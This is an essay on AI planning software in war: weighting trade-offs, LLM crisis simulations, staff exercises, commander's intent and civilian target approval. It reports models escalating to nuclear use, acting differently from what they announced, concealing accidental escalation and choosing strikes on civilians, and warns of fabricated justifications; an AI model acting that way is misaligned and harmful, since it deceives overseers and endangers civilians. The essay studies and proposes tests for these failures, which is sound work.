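A staff can also rerun software as many times as it likes, which no general can match. In the invented example, with *w* at 0.1, A ranks first if *k* is below about 1.3, B if it is between 1.3 and 11, and C if it is above 11. Those ranges would give a president a clearer account of the choice than Obama got in 2009, and she would not need an exact value for *k*. To choose between B and C, she would only need to decide whether a wider war would be worse than losing about 1,100 soldiers.

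*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a similar case on a small scale. A commander planning an evacuation with an uncrewed ground vehicle sees three routes on its console. The fastest has the highest risk of detection, and the others offer more cover. The commander adjusts the settings and compares the results before choosing. The console presents the trade-off well, but somebody had already decided that it was between speed and detection. If the best-hidden route ran past a school, the commander would need a map or another officer to find that out.

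The settings of decision software also need supervision. CSET advises commanders to prepare their forces to adjust the software as conditions and tolerance for risk change. A setting for acceptable risk works much like a rule of engagement, so a government has as much reason to ask for a report when somebody changes it as when a commander tightens the rules.

Leaders may also prefer not to choose *w*, because a document stating that one soldier counts as much as six civilians could end up in a newspaper or a courtroom. A defense secretary who would rather not be asked, like Laird in Lavelle's account, could leave *w* blank, let the software use its default, and later say truthfully that he had never chosen a value.

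Developers could build a planner that ranks options only after an authorized official has entered and signed for the weights. That would work for a written score like the one in the example. A language model has no field where an official can enter them, so the government would have to test how its recommendations change as the expected deaths and risks change, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

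## How do language models behave in simulated crises and planning exercises?

Researchers have mostly tested language models in war games by having them play national leaders. The model reads about a crisis, chooses its country's actions, learns what the other side did and chooses again. These games show how a model weighs territory, reputation and lives when nobody has told it what each is worth. They show less about how a model would draft plans for a government with its own aims.

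### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. One country had the better nuclear arsenal and the other the larger army, loosely like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

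On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until the turn was over. The actions came from a 30-step ladder adapted from Kahn's, which ran from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional attacks and nuclear threats to the destruction of the enemy's capital and cities. Payne numbered the steps from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Occasionally the program raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps to represent an accident, and told only the model that had chosen the action.

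The models often did not do what they had announced. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but at middle levels they went further than announced 70 percent of the time. After accidents, no model told its opponent that the escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited the models to consider doing so. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks for which Payne could observe a later turn.

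No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing. The mildest action the models took was "Return to Start Line", which they chose 45 times. Payne classes it as the status quo, but its description has all forces returning to their pre-crisis positions, which a diplomat might well call a withdrawal. His claim that no model withdrew is therefore a little too strong.

### Does the 95 percent refer to threats or use?

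Press accounts of the study give a figure of 95 percent but differ on what it measures. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats, but Payne says on the same page that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reports that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games.

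In 20 of the paper's 21 games, both sides at least signaled that they might use nuclear weapons. Also in 20 of the 21, at least one side reached step 450, "Limited Nuclear Use", or higher. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which never went beyond signaling. Claude reached step 450 or higher in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent.

The second figure overstates use, because two of the steps above 450 are threats made without firing a weapon. At step 850 a country targets the enemy's cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it gives a last warning. Payne mentions three occasions when a country made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if no one used one later in any of those games, 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent, still included nuclear use. Some of that use may have been accidental, since accidents occurred in 18 games.

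Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice. Claude never reached it.

### Deadlines and the rules for winning

Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew, though half of these games ended in a decisive win well before the deadline. The table's win counts exclude games between copies of the same model.

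| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average step without a deadline | Average step with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 percent of those with one, while Claude went from winning all of its games to winning a third. The samples are small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games, all six would have landed in the eight deadline games about 3 percent of the time. Its choices are better evidence that its behavior changed, because it reached step 450 in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one.

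The deadlines may not have caused the change, because Payne did not play the same crisis with and without one. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. In one of the deadline games, Payne's prompt told each side that survival required "decisive nuclear action", and in another he warned of the regime's destruction and wrote that "all options must be considered". He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story that came with it. A defense ministry still has good reason to test a model in several kinds of crisis, because GPT-5.2 would have looked reliably cautious if tested only in the open-ended games.

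The rules also favored escalation. On each turn, the side that had chosen the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory. Winning did not depend on how many people died, and neither side could win by reaching a settlement. In one game the prize was a mining concession that would go to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, used a tactical nuclear weapon, and won. In its written reasoning, it described the alternative as "certain strategic defeat".

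Payne thinks GPT-5.2 acted against its own strategic interests when it held back in the open-ended games. He suspects it was restrained because human raters rewarded harmless answers during its training, though he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. But how much territory is worth a nuclear war is a political question, and the game's scoring rules had already settled it. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for all 40 turns and ended with one side about half a point behind. A government that cared more about avoiding nuclear war than about the disputed land might consider that the best result of the tournament.

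Critics could also say that the Cold War setting and the character sketches led the models to behave as they did. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and dramatic. Payne replies that each model played both sides and kept its own style, so the setting did not determine the outcome. This is a good explanation of the differences between the models, but the prompt they shared might still have made all three escalate.

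### Earlier games and a test of targeting

Two studies from 2024 had already raised concerns about escalation. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time control eight fictional nations, scored how far the nations escalated, and found that several models tended to escalate. Axios, apparently describing the same work, reported that early versions of ChatGPT and Claude sometimes used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

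Later researchers used newer models and measured more than escalation. Payne had different companies' models play against each other and distinguished what they announced from what they did. He criticizes earlier work for typically relying on single decisions or simplified payoffs, but the simulated nations in Rivera's study acted over many turns. Unlike Lamparth's study, Payne's did not compare the models with human players, so it cannot show whether people would have escalated less under the same rules.

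In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted Rivera's simulation to study which targets models choose. Six fictional nations, all run by the same model, spent 14 days in a war that began with one nation's surprise attack on another. Each day a nation could choose up to three actions from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on facilities with both military and civilian uses, such as ports and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including hospitals and refugee camps. The descriptions of the civilian strikes stated the harm they would cause.

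Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 ordered at least one strike on civilians in 20 simulations and averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation. OpenAI's GPT-4o ordered at least one in about a third of its simulations and averaged 1.50, and Google's Gemini-2.5 did so in 5 and averaged 0.90. These figures varied little whether the war was set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

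These strikes were a small share of the models' actions. Six nations taking three actions a day for 14 days can take 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1's average was only about 1 percent of the maximum. But a planner with a small chance of error on each decision can still make an error in most campaigns. The strikes also became more common over time. The daily share of simulations with a strike on civilians averaged 2.5 percent over the first four days and 25 percent over the last five. Drinkall did not test why. Perhaps the growing record of violence in the prompt made the models more likely to choose further violence. The prompt also told the models the current day and that there were 14 in total, so every simulation had a deadline.

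Drinkall concludes that a government choosing a model also chooses how much legal and moral risk to accept. The results support this for the models as sold, because the models behaved differently under identical instructions. But half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and Drinkall barely tested other wordings. The instructions printed in the paper contain no rules of engagement and do not mention the laws of war, so we can't tell how well the models would have obeyed such rules. Each model was also its nation's "decision authority" and controlled both foreign policy and the armed forces. Like Payne's leaders, it had no superior whose aims it could misunderstand.

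### Staffs using a chatbot

The models in both studies acted alone, but a military staff would normally discuss a model's suggestions before acting on them. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 that used Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o.

In the first exercise, on July 1, Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, but both the students and Donovan left out Taiwan. The lead facilitator noticed and said that students had stopped addressing Taiwan since it dropped out of the news.

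The second exercise, on July 18, was a war game about the Pacific. The organizers had learned from earlier trials to discourage the team from using the software, Donovan, at the start. When they allowed it, the team immediately asked for solutions. Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players discovered this about thirty minutes into the game, and one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

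Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and they do not compare either group with one that lacked the software. They argue that Donovan omitted Taiwan because language models can only extend patterns from past data and cannot reason about something without precedent. That is unconvincing here, because Taiwan is among the most discussed subjects in US-China relations. A simpler explanation is that neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, so Donovan had no cue to bring it up. On this account, the software repeated the staff's own oversight. A different prompt might have corrected it, but the staff would first have had to suspect that something was missing.

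The exercises are more useful for showing the limits of proposed remedies. Wilcox and Metcalf advise people to think about a problem before consulting the software. The team in the Pacific game had at least started without it, but they still judged later ideas against the software's plan and were slow to abandon it. Wilcox and Metcalf also suggest letting officers watch the software fail in training. That might have helped the player who deferred to the machine, but it would do less for the strategists, who received an answer with nothing visibly wrong in it.

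### Will AI mainly change how people think?

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, Leo Keay says he thinks abstract games like Payne's offer limited insight into real crises. He expects AI to affect nuclear strategy mainly by changing how people think about escalation, because it will let them explore many more ways a war could unfold. Payne agrees that nobody is about to give a chatbot control of missiles, but he told Axios that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

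Keay gives his models more realistic material, including scenarios of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a war between the United States, China and Russia in 2035, along with doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games. He runs each simulation hundreds of times under varying conditions. The first use of nuclear weapons tends to come when a country is about to lose the conventional war in one region, before its survival is at stake. Nuclear use usually stays limited, and decisive victories are rare.

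Some abstract games do have the defect he describes. Drinkall cites a hypothesis by the scholar John Emery that highly abstract, computer-assisted games encourage escalation because they hide the harm to people. But realistic material also contains assumptions. A model given doctrine about limited nuclear war may produce limited nuclear wars because of that doctrine. Keay says his human exercises and his own analysis point the same way, but they could share the assumptions of the material he selected. His article does not name the models or report how many runs produced each result.

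If Keay is right that the main effect will be on people's thinking, the War College exercises matter more, because they show how that effect can go wrong. A staff that studies hundreds of simulated wars could still miss a subject that appears in none of them.

### A test with a stated political aim

Few tests give an AI planner a government's political aim and then check its plans against that aim. Drinkall describes some that come closer to doing this than the crisis games do. COA-GPT, from 2024, tests whether a model's courses of action fit a strategy and respond to a commander's input. A 2025 test by Mavi and colleagues gives models unlawful targeting orders and checks whether they refuse. But a lawful, militarily sound plan can still work against the government's political aim.

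A better test could use an invented war resembling Korea. An enemy has seized a border province, and its aircraft fly from bases in a neighboring great power. The planner would work for a government and have no authority to act. It would receive the same map, forces and intelligence every time, with one of three instructions:

| Instruction to the planner | What a suitable plan does about the bases |
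|---|---|
| Recover the province and keep the great power out of the war | Leaves them alone, or tells leaders that attacking them could defeat the aim |
| Overthrow the enemy government, even at the risk of war with the great power | May attack them |
| Recover the province and keep the great power out; do not attack its territory | Leaves them alone |

If the planner recommends attacking the bases under the first instruction and not the third, it can obey an explicit ban but cannot work out the limit from the aim. If the first two instructions produce the same plan, the aim had no effect. A similar warning sign appeared in McChrystal's proposal, when the goal changed but the number of troops did not. Officers and diplomats could also read each plan without seeing the instruction and guess what the government wanted. If they usually guessed wrong, the plans would not reflect the government's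 aim.

Researchers should repeat each version with different wording, and with and without a deadline, while keeping everything else the same. The test should also run for many turns, because strikes on civilians became more common late in Drinkall's simulations. Midway through some runs, the government could settle for less, as Moltke expected governments to do, and the planner would have to adjust. The scoring should give no points for territory beyond the province. The planner should also be able to recommend waiting or negotiating, and researchers should read the options it rejected as well as those it presented.

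The number of runs also matters. If a planner defeated the government's aim in 2 percent of its plans, a test of 30 runs, the number Drinkall gave each model, would miss the fault about 55 percent of the time. Researchers would need about 150 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

Human staffs should take the same test, some working alone and some with the software. Officers also misread political aims, and a planner that does so less often might be worth using. Comparing the two groups would show whether people catch the software's mistakes or adopt them. If the judges often disagree about whether plans respect the aim, including the human plans, the instruction may be at fault, and the government would have reason to rewrite it before giving it to any planner.

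## Can commander's intent convey political ends to an AI planner?

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, which subordinates follow when the plan no longer fits the situation. It is part of mission command, in which a superior states what to achieve and why, and lets subordinates decide how. A government that wants an AI planner to respect its political aims could give the planner a similar statement.

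### From Jena to the current manual

After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst looked for better ways to command large armies on wide battlefields. They realized that officers on the spot often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Moltke later urged commanders to issue only the most essential orders, warning that a general who keeps intervening does other people's work and takes on more than he can handle. The German army wrote this method, known as *Auftragstaktik* or "mission tactics", into its regulations in 1888. A superior gave a subordinate a goal, resources and a time limit, and the subordinate could depart from earlier instructions if the situation required it.

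Moltke used the method to pass a general's purposes down to other soldiers and did not intend it to give ministers a say in a campaign.

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a doctrine manual, traces the American version to this German tradition. The Army had also been using the term for staff functions and computer systems, and the 2019 edition dropped those uses because they had confused people. The manual describes an intent statement that may have three parts:

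- The purpose is the broader reason for the operation, including how it serves the higher commander's aims.
- The key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, such as holding a piece of ground.
- The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants when the operation ends, for the enemy, the terrain, the civilians and his own force.

Commanders write their intent statements themselves and, if possible, deliver them in person so that listeners can ask questions. A statement should be no longer than a brief paragraph, so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. Staffs develop courses of action from it, and it later limits what subordinates may do on their own initiative.

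### Why it works between people

In April 1864, during the American Civil War, General Ulysses S. Grant told General William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Grant had also written that he wanted all parts of the army to work together. Six days later Sherman sent a plan and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Grant could check from this reply that Sherman understood how his campaign fitted with the others.

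An exchange like this depends on shared training, which gives officers a common vocabulary and similar ideas of what a sensible plan looks like. It also depends on trust in both directions, because subordinates take initiative more readily if they expect their commander to support them afterwards. Subordinates can also ask when something is unclear. The U.S. Army tells them to report a changed situation and recommend a response if there is time. If they can't reach their commander, or if waiting would mean missing a brief opportunity, it tells them to act within the commander's intent.

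### One intent, two plans

Suppose a coastal state has been attacking merchant ships in a strait with armed drones. A second government decides on one night of strikes and writes this intent:

> Purpose: to end the attacks on merchant ships and bring the coastal state back to the talks on the strait.
>
> Key tasks: destroy the drone launch sites and the network that controls the drones. Avoid civilian deaths.
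>
> End state: the coastal state cannot attack ships in the strait, and our forces have left its waters and airspace.

Under the coastal plan, cruise missiles would hit four launch sites and two radio relay stations on the shore, which the enemy could replace in about three months. The headquarters plan would also hit the navy's headquarters in the capital, where officers direct the drones. The missiles would arrive at night, when the building is almost empty. The enemy would need a year to rebuild the network.

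Both plans fit the wording. The headquarters plan arguably fits it better, because it disables the drones for longer, and a planner could claim that a heavier blow will bring the enemy back to the talks sooner. But suppose diplomats know that the navy minister is the main supporter of talks in a divided cabinet, and that a strike on the capital would probably force him out. Then the headquarters plan would stop the drones and end any chance of talks. The government could rewrite the intent like this:

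> Our purpose is to end the attacks on merchant ships while leaving the coastal state's government able and willing to return to the talks. We do not seek to overthrow it. The key tasks are to protect shipping during the talks by destroying the launch sites and coastal relay stations, and to leave the government able to reach its forces so that it can order them to stop. In the end state, there have been no drone attacks for about three months, the talks are under way, and our forces are outside the coastal state's waters and airspace. If these aims conflict, let some drones survive. Refer any target outside the coastal strip to the defense minister.

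This version rules out the headquarters plan unless the minister approves it. It also gives the purpose of each task, how long the effect must last, and what to give up if the aims conflict. Intent statements often omit the last of these, and when software scores plans, its weights determine that kind of trade-off.

The repaired intent would still allow a plan whose missiles cross the airspace of the country hosting the talks. Even if the government forbade that, the plan might schedule the strike on a religious holiday. An instruction is underspecified when several plans satisfy it and its author would reject some of them. Every practical intent statement is underspecified, so its reader has to supply what it leaves out. A naval officer might think of the host's airspace, or call someone to ask. Scoring software would not account for the airspace unless somebody had listed it, and a language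 model might make an unstated assumption about it.

A government could write a longer statement of intent for planning software, which can store ten pages as easily as one paragraph. But the officials checking the plan would also have to know those pages, and a longer statement is more likely to contain contradictions.

Political aims can also get lost as orders pass down the chain of command. The planning system that Park and colleagues propose would analyze the text of written orders to extract the higher commander's intent. For a brigade, that means the intent of the division and corps commanders. The president is several levels further up, so his purpose reaches the software only if each commander in between repeats it.

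### Giving a planner political guidance

The simplest method is to give a language model the intent in plain words. In *COA-GPT* (2024), an experiment at the Army Research Laboratory, the model receives a description of the mission and military doctrine, then drafts a course of action. People see the draft as a map with a short summary, type comments, and get a new draft. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used the same comments for each plan. One comment was to have both aviation units attack the enemy's aviation unit, and another specified which unit should hold a particular bridge and how to divide the rest. Because these comments were orders about how to fight, the experiment could test whether the model accepts corrections but not whether it can infer a political limit from a purpose.

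The approved plans then went through repeated simulated battles. According to Gallitelli's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), a plan gained 10 points for destroying an enemy unit or taking key terrain, and lost 10 when a friendly unit was destroyed or retreated. The researchers also counted losses on each side. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, compares this to the body count in Vietnam and objects that it leaves out civilians' attitudes and long-term consequences. On such a score, the headquarters plan would probably beat the coastal plan because it destroys more. Gallitelli still sees a use for such software, because a staff usually has time to compare only two or three plans and the model can draft dozens.

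Hard constraints are rules that the software applies to every plan, such as discarding any plan with a target in the capital. Engineers can test such rules exhaustively, and a model cannot bypass them if a separate program enforces them. But they cover only the dangers somebody listed. An earlier paper by Devitt, also called *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives", modeled on the instructions patients write for when they can no longer speak for themselves. A commander would set limits on what an autonomous weapon may do in various situations, partly to create a legal link between the weapon's actions and a responsible person. Patients' directives sometimes fail because the patient anticipated a different illness, and a commander's could likewise fail in a situation the commander did not anticipate.

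A planner could also learn the priorities of a particular person. DARPA (2022) launched In the Moment, a program for difficult decisions on which experts disagree, so there are no agreed answers for training an AI system. Its researchers have worked mainly on medical triage. They measure how strongly a person holds certain priorities, then try to make an AI system decide as that person would. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) does this mostly through the prompt, which describes a priority such as fairness or risk aversion and tells the model whether to rate high or low on it.

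*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example with two injured people, a thief and someone who had tried to stop him. The thief was more badly hurt, and the unadjusted model treated him first. When the researchers set the model to give great weight to what people deserve, it treated the other person first.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the program's evaluation team, reports results for 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. The team measured four priorities, including how far participants favored their own unit and how much they valued their own safety. The adjusted AI matched people's choices significantly better than the unadjusted one on all four. Participants also trusted an AI more when its choices resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so resemblance accounted for roughly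 5 percent of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to one of the two AIs, they picked the adjusted one 85 percent of the time. Two of the researchers work for Kitware, a contractor that builds the AI.

Britain's defense laboratory, Dstl, ran similar trials in October 2025 and told the medics only afterwards that they had been judging an AI. Its *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes the design but gives no results. The American program has moved to a phase that aims at delegation without human supervision and extends to cybersecurity, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*.

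These results suggest that a few stated priorities can change a model's choices in a predictable direction. They don't show that the choices were better or settle whose priorities a military planner should copy. Medics preferred an AI that agreed with them. A general would probably prefer a planner that shared his priorities, but one that shared MacArthur's priorities in 1951 would have been wrong for Truman. To convey political ends, the profile would have to come from the elected leader and cover allies and enemies as well as patients.

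A government could leave the planner's way of deciding unchanged and require it to explain how each part of a plan serves the intent, much as Sherman did for Grant. For the headquarters plan, a useful explanation would state the assumption that a heavier blow will bring the enemy back to the talks, and a diplomat could reject that assumption. But CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* shows one way this can happen without deceit. The researchers ran the model several times, took its most common answer, and displayed one explanation chosen at random from the runs that gave that answer. Officials should therefore check an explanation's claims about the enemy and the allies for themselves.

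Finally, the planner could be required to refer a plan to higher command when it crosses a listed limit. The later *Meaningful Human Command* shows how this might work with a story about an uncrewed vehicle evacuating a wounded soldier. The commander tells the vehicle to report back if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. When a fallen tree forces a 7 percent detour, the vehicle sends a request for permission, but it doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway because the commander's main aim was to save the soldier's life, and he approves once the message reaches him.

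That is a good outcome for an ambulance, and it follows the Army's rule for subordinates who lose contact. The same rule would be dangerous for a political limit. If the planner in the strike example could not reach the defense minister, it should leave the capital alone. Each line therefore needs an instruction for what to do when nobody answers, and for political limits that instruction should usually be to wait. Listing lines also does not settle how officials could keep up with frequent referrals or requests to approve individual targets.

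### Does intent need a human reader?

*Meaningful Human Command* argues that commander's intent already suits delegation to machines. Commanders have never controlled everything their subordinates do, so they state a purpose and set bounds. Continuous control of a machine requires a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it gives up much of the machine's speed. The commander and the unit would remain accountable under existing military rules.

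Drawing on earlier work, the paper also rates how well the principles of mission command apply to machines. Competence and accepting risk get a "Yes", and mutual trust gets a "No". Shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative all get "Yes and No". Commanders convey purpose mainly through those four, so the ratings give a government little reassurance. The ambulance story is fictional, and everyone in it wants the same thing. The paper also predicts that a machine will divide its mission among other machines, each of which would have to fill the gaps in the intent again.

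Wilcox and Metcalf think mission command cannot be automated because it rests on trust, on a commander's feeling for his troops, and on people who accept responsibility for a plan. They want the officer who briefs a plan to be responsible for its consequences, and they advise staff to stop using the software when it weakens their understanding of the mission. They warn that agents working against the commander's intent would produce fighting that conflicts with its political purpose.

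They are right about responsibility. Army doctrine lets commanders delegate authority but not responsibility, and a program cannot face a court-martial. That is a reason to have an officer who understands the plan and answers for it, which is possible even when software drafted it. The need for accountability doesn't show that software interprets intent worse than a tired staff officer would. Giving human staffs and software the same test, as in the invented border war, would show which interprets it better.

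People also misread political intent, as General Lavelle partly did. Written intent given to an AI planner would at least leave a record, while Laird's reported advice to Lavelle left none. But a leader who wants to avoid blame could make the written intent as vague as that advice.

### Following a bad intent too well

A planner can also fail by doing exactly what its superiors asked. One told in the autumn of 1950 to unify Korea might have kept proposing routes to the Yalu after Chinese troops appeared, as MacArthur's headquarters in effect did. The Army wants subordinates to depart from a plan that no longer serves the intent, but the intent can be mistaken too. Some officers will say when they think it is, as Bush's commanders did when they argued against the surge in Iraq.

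Copying a person's priorities carries the same risk. A model set to match a medic who strongly favors his own unit will favor that unit. If this preference overrode the severity of injuries, as the priority for deserving people did in *ALIGN*, the model could put a lightly wounded member of that unit ahead of a dying prisoner. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment.

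Letting a planner substitute a wiser aim would be worse, because software would be openly setting the political goal. The planner should be able to object to the aim but not change it. In the strike example, the coastal state might halt its attacks and agree to talks the day before the missiles launch. It would still have its drones, so a planner that faithfully followed the government's intent could keep recommending the strike. The government could prevent this by adding one line to the intent: "If the attacks stop or the coastal state accepts talks, hold the strike and ask us."

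## Can civilians still approve targets at machine speed?

An AI planner that stops to ask permission can proceed only if someone has time to answer. In March 2026, retired admiral Mark Montgomery estimated that the American military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day in Iran and striking most of them. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* also quotes his guess that the next strike might follow in under four hours.

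If one official had to approve all 1,000 targets in one ten-hour day, he would have 36 seconds for each. At five minutes each, the list would take him about 83 hours. In Kosovo, where the commanding general approved about ten fixed targets a day, five minutes each would have taken 50 minutes a day.

Nine officials working ten-hour days could spend five minutes on each of the day's 1,000 targets, and would cost very little compared with the bombs. But none of them would be the defense secretary, and none would see the whole day's list. At machine speed, the few people whom voters can hold responsible cannot personally review every target.

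Checking a random sample of targets takes less work than checking them all, but it catches few errors and is more useful for estimating how common they are. Suppose 2 percent of 1,000 daily targets are wrong, and reviewers who never make mistakes check a random 5 percent before the strikes. On average, they find one of the 20 wrong targets each day and let the other 19 through. On about one day in three, they find none. After ten days, though, they have checked 500 targets and can say with fair confidence that the error rate is between about 1 and 3 percent.

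Sampling catches more errors when reviewers know where errors cluster. If 200 of the 1,000 targets are based on old records and contain 15 of the 20 errors, checking those 200 takes about 17 hours and could catch all 15.

### Five ways to approve

A government can have civilians approve each target, approve whole categories of targets, or review only strikes expected to cause civilian casualties above a threshold. It can also let strikes go ahead unless a civilian official vetoes them in time (veto by exception), or have civilians review a sample afterwards. The workloads below assume 1,000 targets a day and five minutes per target reviewed.

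| Arrangement | Judgments that reach a civilian | Judgments that do not | Daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-target approval | Whether each target is worth its likely costs | Options the staff left off the list | 83 hours |
| Category approval | Which parts of the enemy state to attack, and which places to spare | How a particular strike weighs lives against military gain | Little, until the war changes |
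| Approval by threshold | The strikes expected to kill the most civilians | Strikes below the line, and diplomatic harm that costs no lives | 2.5 hours if 3 percent exceed the threshold |
| Veto by exception | Whatever the official notices in time | Everything he does not get to | Up to 83 hours, or none |
| Sampling with later review | Patterns, such as a rising error rate | Any single strike before it happens | About 4 hours for a 5 percent sample |

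An official can review the same list of targets under per-target approval or a veto by exception. If he falls behind, strikes wait under per-target approval but go ahead under the veto. With four hours' notice of each strike, about 167 would be pending at any moment in a campaign of this size, so a government that adopted the veto would in practice be delegating most of the decisions.

None of the five arrangements limits the pace of the campaign. If the enemy makes an offer at noon and the cabinet needs until midnight to consider it, 500 strikes happen in between. Civilians could set a daily maximum, or require a new order every few days for the bombing to continue. Each is a plainly political decision that would take them a few minutes.

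### Four sets of drone rules

The United States has moved back and forth between centralized and delegated approval for strikes outside its declared war zones, in countries such as Yemen and Somalia. In 2013 President Obama required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. The target also had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. Senior officials and lawyers from several departments reviewed each name. Obama approved the overall plans and decided on individual targets himself when officials disagreed or the target was American.

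In 2017 President Trump dropped the imminent-threat requirement and most of the review in Washington. He approved a plan for each country, and commanders chose the targets. In 2022 President Biden again required the President's approval to add a person to the list, although commanders could still strike without that approval to defend American or partner forces. In 2025 Trump's second administration handed more of these decisions back to commanders.

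New America, a research organization in Washington, counted about 50 American strikes and raids in Somalia during Obama's eight years and 219 during Trump's first four. Delegation was only one reason for the increase. Trump also approved a larger campaign against the jihadist group al-Shabaab, and strikes had already been rising in 2016. But while Trump had decided to fight in Somalia, his rules approved strikes by category, so the campaign could quadruple without anybody in Washington having to approve its size.

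Centralized approval did not prevent factual mistakes. In January 2015 an American drone strike near the Afghan–Pakistani border killed two hostages held by al-Qaida, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. Obama said afterwards that hundreds of hours of surveillance had given no sign of them. The officials had time and high standards, but they did not know the hostages were there.

The drone rules also do not show that Obama's method could work in a large war. His officials considered a small number of people, often over weeks, and could refuse a strike without losing a battle elsewhere. The rules are more useful for judging which decisions to reserve for civilians. All four versions left the choice of country to the President but differed on who applied the standards to each person.

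### Deferring to the machine

Even with enough time, an approver may defer too readily to a machine's suggestion, a tendency called automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to report, while those without it noticed 97 percent of the same events. When the other instruments showed that the aid's recommendation was wrong, students still followed it about 65 percent of the time.

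Professionals also defer to automated advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 percent right and the most experienced 46 percent.

Experience helped, but reviewers who check a 5 percent sample and spot 46 percent of the errors in it would still catch only about one error in 44, compared with one in 20 if they spotted every error in the sample. The study used mammograms, not targets, and the researchers planted the wrong ratings, so the real figure for target review could be higher or lower.

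Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to targeting in 2024, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, while people with a little knowledge trusted it too readily. The bias leveled off among those who knew more. This suggests that officials need thorough training, because a short briefing might leave them in the overconfident group. But the participants were members of the public and faced no consequences.

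*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, warns that when one program does the work of several specialists, the reviewer decides only whether to trust the program and no longer weighs the identification, the weapon and the expected damage separately. The ICRC wants reviewers to be able to check the program's output against another source.

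A government could test how well its reviewers catch errors by adding false entries to their target lists, as airports test baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto scans. If reviewers approve 70 percent of the false entries, their approval is a weak check. The false entries would need fictitious coordinates that no weapon would accept, so that a missed one could not lead to a strike.

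### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon began an investigation in March, and officials say it has been all but complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers want to delay publication until at least after the midterms. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing.

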